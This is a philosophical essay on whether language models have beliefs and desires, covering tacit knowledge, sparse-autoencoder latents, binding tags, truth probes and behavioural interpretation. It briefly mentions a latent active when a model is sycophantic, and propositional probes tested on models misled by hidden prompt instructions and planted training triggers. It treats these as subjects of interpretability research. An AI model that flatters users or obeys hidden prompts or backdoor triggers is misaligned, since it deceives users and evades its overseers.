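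This is a strong objection to the idea of a complete catalogue, but it is less clear whether it helps to defend beliefs. If tacit knowledge counts as belief, a network could believe that dogs have fur without having a separate part for that belief, and the 1990 argument would fail. Dennett gave the example of a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early", although it contains no such statement.

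Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, gives the best reply. Suppose the program does contain an instruction to move the queen early. It executes this rule but doesn't represent it, any more than a rubber band represents a rule to stretch when pulled. The program cannot use the rule as a premise or revise it in light of evidence. It can do these things with its representation of the pieces' positions, so Cummins thinks that representation is much more like a belief. In other cases, the information is partly outside the system. A list of left and right turns can lead someone to a house without stating where the house is, and it works only on the right streets. The queen may also come out early only because good opponents force it out, in which case the goal is theirs.

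A language model is harder to classify than the chess program. It can write down how a knight moves and then use that sentence as a premise in its reasoning. But its disposition to write the sentence could be tacit, like the calculator's disposition to display "4". To meet Cummins's conditions before writing anything, the model would need an internal representation of the rule that it could use in reasoning and change when it learned that the rule was wrong.

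Spitzer argues that tacit representations are real representations because they carry information and have the function of carrying it. But on this account they represent how to do something, while knowledge that something is the case is still explicit or implicit. The calculator's wiring would therefore represent how to add, not the proposition that 2 + 2 = 4.

The calculator's wiring also takes part in every sum, so it makes little sense to ask whether the calculator used its knowledge that 2 + 2 = 4 on one occasion but not on another. Ramsey and colleagues said the same about the propositions in Network A. Purely tacit knowledge of facts would therefore fail the test of selective causation, and someone who wanted to call it belief would have to argue, as Dennett does, that belief never required so much inner structure.

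## Whether units for concepts can add up to beliefs and desires

If each belief needs a separate inner state, a network has beliefs only if it represents propositions explicitly, and few latents look like propositions. There are latents for the Golden Gate Bridge and for Texas, but neither a bridge nor a state can be true or false. A network would need some way to get from units like these to the thought that the bridge is large or that Dallas is in Texas.

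### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts, the propositions that combine them, and the attitudes a system takes to those propositions. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the proposition still doesn't determine the system's attitude to it. A system that represents members of some group as unsuccessful might believe this, have it as a goal, give it a certain probability, or suppose it for the sake of argument. These attitudes would lead to very different actions.

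Chalmers thinks sparse autoencoders are much better at finding concepts than at finding propositions or attitudes. Chalmers says just under half of the 34 million latents in the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet seem interpretable, but notes that Claude did the interpreting, which complicates the figure. Most of the examples fit concepts, such as Rwanda or sadness. A few might fit propositions, such as the latent for unsafe code, which could mean "this code is unsafe". A latent for the model's own uncertainty, if there is one, would be closer to an attitude.

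Other latents may not represent what their labels suggest. One is active when the model is sycophantic, but a person can flatter others without having the concept of flattery. Chalmers considers sycophancy more a trait or disposition than a concept. The latent could still be part of a goal of being sycophantic, but the published results do not show this.

A latent's label usually names a topic, so it is a poor guide to whether the latent stands for a proposition. One could test the unsafe-code latent by comparing its activity on code with a security hole, on safe code, and on a remark that nobody has found anything unsafe. If the remark activates it as strongly as the hole does, it probably stands for the topic of unsafe code. If the hole activates it even when nobody mentions safety, and the safe code and the remark do not, it behaves more like a judgement about the code.

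### The dog, the man and the bite

Suppose a model represented "the dog bit the man" by adding up one direction for each concept. The result would be

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{dog}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{bite}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{man}} = \mathbf{d}_{\text{man}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{bite}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{dog}}$$

and the right-hand side is equally good as a representation of "the man bit the dog". A dictionary could rebuild this activation perfectly, and all its labels could be right, but nobody could tell from it who needed the bandage.

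A transformer has a separate activation for each word, so it need not combine the sentence into one sum. But word order alone doesn't show who bit whom, since "the dog bit the man" and "the dog was bitten by the man" both mention the dog first. Separate latents for the dog as biter and the dog as victim would help. With 10,000 things and two general roles, a dictionary would need only 20,000 of them. These latents are not enough when a text describes two events. "The dog bit the man and the cat bit the mouse" would activate the same role latents as "the dog bit the mouse and the cat bit the man", so something also has to bind each biter to its victim.

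Real activations do contain information about roles. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, gave three language models sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. They varied the grammar so that word order alone did not give the answer. A linear classifier using the activation at the end of the sentence identified a person's role with 97.5 to 98.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They then repeated the test using only the part of the activation that the J-lens, a tool for translating activations into words, could express with its 16 best-fitting words. Accuracy fell to between 57.3 and 58.7%, slightly worse than for a random slice of the same size.

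The J-lens directions are not SAE latents, so a dictionary might do better. Still, the result shows that a list of readable concepts can leave out roles that the activation contains. The classifier may not have found a general representation of who acts on whom. On a pair of people it had not been trained on, its accuracy at the end of the sentence was about 28%, far worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to the test's design, but the high scores may partly reflect something specific to doctors and nurses.

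### A unit for every proposition

A dictionary could avoid the problem by having one latent for "the dog bit the man" and another for "the man bit the dog". Consider only propositions in which one thing stands in some relation to another. With 10,000 things that could come first, 1,000 relations and 10,000 things that could come second, there are

$$10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 100{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

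of them, or about 3,000 for every latent in the largest Sonnet dictionary. Adding "Alice thinks that" to the front of each, and then doing the same for 999 other people, would multiply the total by a thousand. Chalmers calls it "out of the question" that a dictionary will encode all propositions this way.

A network might have room for a separate unit for each proposition. With ten features present at once, the worst-case formula from Garg and colleagues requires about 22,000 neurons for a million features and only about 41,000 for 100 billion. It is harder to explain how the network would acquire the right units. Hardly any text says that a dentist insured a volcano, so training could not have prepared a unit for that particular proposition, yet a model can identify who insured what the first time it processes the sentence. Separate units would also fail to explain what philosophers call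 systematicity. In an example from Millière and Buckner, anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". If the two propositions had unrelated units, a model could easily learn one without the other.

A network can feasibly give each proposition its own direction when there are few of them. The board game Othello has 64 squares, each of which is black, white or empty, so 192 simple propositions are enough to describe any position. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) reports that probes trained on its activations could then identify what was on each square with an error rate of only 1.7%. When researchers altered the representation of a square, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board. So a network can have states that have propositional content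 and can be changed separately. The propositions were not quite the expected ones, though, since describing squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white gave very different results.

The counting argument therefore shows that a model with anything like a person's range of beliefs has to represent most propositions by combining reusable parts. It does not rule out that some propositions, perhaps common ones, have their own latents.

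### Tags that say what goes with what

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found one way in which models do this. They gave models short texts which said, for example, that Alice's home is the French capital and Bob's is the Thai one, and asked where each person lives. They proposed that the model adds a tag to each item, and that items which belong together get matching tags:

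| Word | What its activation contains |
|---|---|
| Alice | $\mathbf{f}_{\text{Alice}} + \mathbf{p}_1$ |
| France | $\mathbf{f}_{\text{France}} + \mathbf{q}_1$ |
| Bob | $\mathbf{f}_{\text{Bob}} + \mathbf{p}_2$ |
| Thailand | $\mathbf{f}_{\text{Thailand}} + \mathbf{q}_2$ |

Here each $\mathbf{f}$ stands for the item itself, the $\mathbf{p}$s are tags for people and the $\mathbf{q}$s are tags for countries. When asked about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his and outputs "Bangkok".

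If this is right, exchanging the two countries' tags should make the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt could not observe the tags separately, but they could estimate the difference $\mathbf{q}_2 - \mathbf{q}_1$ by averaging over 500 texts. Adding this difference to the activation for France and subtracting it from the one for Thailand swaps the tags and leaves the countries alone. The model LLaMA 30B then gave answers that agreed with the original text this often:

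| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most persuasive because two interventions that each ruined the answers cancelled out when combined, as the proposal predicts. Ordinary damage would have added up. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

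Feng and Steinhardt also replaced the whole activation for one person's country with one from a different text. The model gave the new country for that person and still answered correctly about the other. So while the model is using the text, the information about Alice can change without affecting the information about Bob. The proposition that Alice lives in Paris is represented by two marked items in different places rather than by a single unit, rather like the scattered sentence in the word processor.

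The tags are fairly general. Removing the model's own tags from a three-person version of the task left accuracy at roughly chance, about a third. Adding tags from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, while tags from a task based on biographies raised it only to 47%. In one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism. The tags also form a continuum, and the model confuses nearby tags but reliably distinguishes distant ones. A binding can therefore be a discrete item even though the space of possible tags has no fixed number of units.

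### Reading out whole propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding to turn activations into a list of propositions. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", their method should return that Greg works as a nurse and Laura as a physicist. As Chalmers describes the design, it has three stages:

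1. Separate probes look for each kind of item, such as names and countries.
2. A further step checks which items the model has bound together, by comparing the part of their activations that carries the tags.
3. The method writes out a proposition for each matching pair.

This would take about 21,000 detectors for the things and relations, plus a general way of matching them, instead of 100 billion detectors, one for every proposition. Earlier probes took a candidate proposition and tested whether the activations supported it. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) did this with propositions about the contents of a beaker, for example.

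Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked when the same information appeared in short stories or in Spanish. They then tested three situations in which models give answers that do not fit the text, because of instructions hidden in the prompt, a trigger planted during training, or gender bias. The decoded propositions still matched the text, which is good evidence that the probes do not simply predict the model's answer. But the method works only with a list of predicates and properties that the researchers choose beforehand. Chalmers suggests combining it with SAEs, which could supply the concepts without such a list, but thinks much work remains.

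Later work complicates this account of binding. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the tags mostly encode the order in which a text introduces its items. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that order works well for items near the beginning or end of a text but is unreliable in the middle. There, the models also use the item's partner as a cue, or a direct pointer to the answer. Someone who relied on the tags alone would miss some bindings in a long text.

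The tags also link Alice to France without specifying whether she lives there or once visited. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts with several relations, such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm" followed by a similar sentence about Jose, Austin and Berlin. In the middle layers of two models with about 8 billion parameters, they found a grid with one coordinate for the person and another for the relation. Berlin occupies the cell for the second person and the second relation. Shifting an activation along the relation coordinate made the model favour the answer for the next relation, while shifts in random directions made little difference. The grid numbers the relations by order of mention, so the information that the second relation is residence has to come from elsewhere.

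A model may also form a proposition only when asked for it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that when a text describes objects being moved between boxes, models tend not to keep an up-to-date record of every box, but to gather the relevant parts of the text once a question names a box. If a person did the same with a transcript, we would say that they worked out what was in the box, not that they had believed it all along.

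### What would mark a content as believed

All these bindings hold only while the text is in use, so they fail the test of persistence. They also do not determine the model's attitude toward what the text says. If a prompt says that Paris is the capital of Italy in a certain story, the model could bind Paris to Italy exactly as it bound Alice to France. Feng and Steinhardt say that a model "believes" a text when it answers in accordance with it, but add in a footnote that they do not claim it has beliefs in the human sense. Their experiments identify something closer to a record of what the text says.

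One candidate for the missing mark is a direction for truth. Researchers show a model many true and false statements and train a probe on its activations to tell the true ones from the false. Herrmann and Levinstein, as reported by Millière and Buckner, think a state found this way counts as belief-like only if it is accurate, coheres with other such states, works the same way across topics, and guides the model's output. The early probes did not meet these conditions, and did worse than chance when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on the negations of statements like those in the training set.

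A later finding suggests why. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Bürger and colleagues concluded that models have two truth-related directions. One, $\mathbf{t}_G$, tracks truth in general. The other, $\mathbf{t}_P$, depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. As a simplified model, let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation then contains

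$$\tau\,\mathbf{t}_G + \tau p\,\mathbf{t}_P$$

A probe that has only seen affirmative statements can use the sum $\mathbf{t}_G + \mathbf{t}_P$. If the two directions are at right angles, its reading is

$$\tau\left(\lVert\mathbf{t}_G\rVert^2 + p\,\lVert\mathbf{t}_P\rVert^2\right)$$

This always has the right sign for affirmative statements. For negated statements it has the wrong sign whenever $\mathbf{t}_P$ is longer than $\mathbf{t}_G$, so the probe classifies the true ones as false and the false ones as true. A probe can fail this way even if the model has a general representation of truth, because the probe mixed that representation with something else.

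Friedman and Duede doubt that better probes would be enough. What a probe finds might track what experts widely believe, which in most training sets would be nearly the same as what is true. It might also track acceptance, a state in which someone treats a claim as settled for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer can accept in court that a client is innocent. Accepted claims guide action and need to be roughly consistent with one another, so they could meet many of the same conditions as beliefs. Friedman and Duede would tell belief from acceptance by varying the evidence and the practical stakes separately. Beliefs should respond to the evidence, while acceptance can also change with the stakes.

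Their proposal is sensible, but it doesn't require abandoning inner states. An experimenter could vary the evidence and the stakes, then observe how activity along a candidate direction changes as well as what the model writes.

### What would mark a content as wanted

There is much less evidence about desires. Chalmers notes that published work on SAEs has not clearly found goals or probabilities. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge latent made the model talk about the bridge, but this does not show that the model wanted to talk about it.

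On the usual account, a system that wants something is disposed to do whatever would bring it about if the system's beliefs were true. A desire alone therefore doesn't determine a fixed output. A system that wants a door open should pull a lever if it believes the lever opens the door, and press a button if it believes the button does. An experimenter with a candidate unit for this goal could change the belief and check whether the unit now made the other action more likely. A latent that always makes the same words more likely would fail this test.

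The closest evidence concerns intentions and comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues found that when a model writes a rhyming couplet, latents for possible last words of the second line can be active before the model starts that line. Friedman and Duede report that Williams has compared such states with a standard list of what intentions do. The states seem to direct the writing towards a result, which can lie at least ten tokens ahead. But they do not commit the model as firmly as an intention should, because a rival last word continues to influence the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a fallback in mind and choose first steps that leave it open. One couplet is not enough to show whether the rival word's influence is a lack of commitment or ordinary caution.

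### If the units are smaller than beliefs

An eliminativist can accept nearly all of this. To undermine the 1990 argument, a code had to encode propositions, and a set of concepts is not a set of beliefs. This reply is hard to maintain where binding works well. Millière and Buckner recall Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 dilemma, that a neural network either fails to explain systematic thought or explains it by implementing a system of structured symbols. Feng and Steinhardt found binding tags in every sufficiently large model from two families. If those tags are part of a symbol system, the network contains separate propositional states, at least about the text it is processing. The eliminativist has a stronger case about lasting knowledge, because none of the binding experiments tested it.

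Others think something like belief is built from concepts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when one feature unites the many ways something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, can appear. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it has learned factual connections between features, for instance that the bridge is in San Francisco. It has principled understanding when it finds a rule that covers many facts.

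At the second level, the beliefs would be the connections. In the simplest case, one neuron stands for the bridge, another for being in San Francisco, and a single strong weight between them is the fact. Ramsey and colleagues had already set such networks aside. Beckmann and Queloz think that the same principle applies when features are directions. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the direction for the bridge and $\mathbf{s}$ the one for San Francisco, and let $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ do the same for the Eiffel Tower and Paris. A layer could store both facts in the matrix

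$$W = \mathbf{s}\,\mathbf{g}^{\top} + \mathbf{r}\,\mathbf{t}^{\top}$$

If the directions have length one, then

$$W\mathbf{g} = \mathbf{s} + (\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{r}$$

which is nearly $\mathbf{s}$ as long as the two landmarks' directions hardly overlap. Every weight in $W$ may contribute to both facts, but subtracting $\mathbf{s}\,\mathbf{g}^{\top}$ erases the first and leaves the second. Such a connection would be lasting, separable and about something that can be true or false. Whether models store facts so neatly is another matter, given that Shone and Dunlap had to change many neurons before a model lost a fact.

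Even a neat connection would not amount to a belief. The term $\mathbf{s}\,\mathbf{g}^{\top}$ leads from the bridge to the city but not back. Chalmers describes a similar weakness in an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who altered a middle layer of GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also gave related answers, such as advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not supply "the Eiffel Tower" when a prompt left blank the name of a tower in Rome. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would usually give both answers. The model has presumably also learned where Santa Claus lives, and a connection of this form does not distinguish a belief about him from knowledge of what people say about him.

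The third level raises a problem for the demand that each belief be stored separately. Networks sometimes memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly begin to do well on new ones, while measures of their internal complexity fall. Beckmann and Queloz think such a network has found a simpler principle and no longer needs the memorised examples. If the demand were right, the network would lose beliefs just as it came to understand its subject. A defender of the demand could answer that the network now has one general belief and infers the rest, as people work out most sums.

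Chalmers would loosen the notion of an attitude instead. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, and Chalmers is willing to call these generalised propositional attitudes without saying that the thermostat has a mind. The notion also covers representations that aren't structured like sentences, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings. Chalmers accepts that common-sense belief and desire may be crude categories, but thinks it would be very hard to explain people or AI systems without something like models and goals. Generalised attitudes are probably enough for predicting what a system will do in practice. But they concede a good deal to eliminativism, because a thermostat has nothing like Clouseau's two grounds, only one of which he may have used. Chalmers could reply that the generalised attitudes of more complicated systems can have more of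 the features of ordinary beliefs. How many of those features a state needs is a judgement call, which Ramsey and colleagues left open.

### Letting behaviour decide

The remaining position is that no inner unit can qualify as a belief or desire without evidence about what the whole system does. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust inner representations by the standards of several philosophical theories. They add that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and find the evidence for those suggestive in games but inconclusive overall. Friedman and Duede go further and would begin with behaviour across many kinds of conversation. They borrow an analogy from neuroscience, that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Once we know that birds fly by flapping their wings, we can ask what feathers contribute. (Cappelen and Dever,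 in Millière and Buckner's account, would attribute beliefs to language models from their conversation alone, without any evidence about mechanisms.)

However, behaviour may fit more than one set of beliefs and desires. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the probability of rain, $p$, multiplied by how much they mind getting wet, $u$, exceeds the nuisance of carrying it. A person with $p = 0.9$ and $u = 2$ and a person with $p = 0.1$ and $u = 18$ have the same product, 1.8, so they make the same choice whatever the nuisance. Bets on the weather might distinguish these two people, but *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, recalls Quine and Davidson's argument that incompatible interpretations can fit all the evidence, even if we assume that the agent is rational. If so, the complete log of a system's beliefs and goals that Chalmers proposes as a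 long-term aim would partly reflect the interpreter's choices.

The same difficulty arises in interpreting people, so it gives no special reason to deny beliefs to networks. Evidence about internal states can also reduce it. If one state in the umbrella carrier followed the weather forecast and another did not, we could reasonably treat the first as the probability and estimate $u$ from the choices. Some differences may not show in behaviour at all. Clouseau might say and do the same things whether he relied on his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train, so anyone who thinks there is a fact about which belief he relied on has to look for it inside him.
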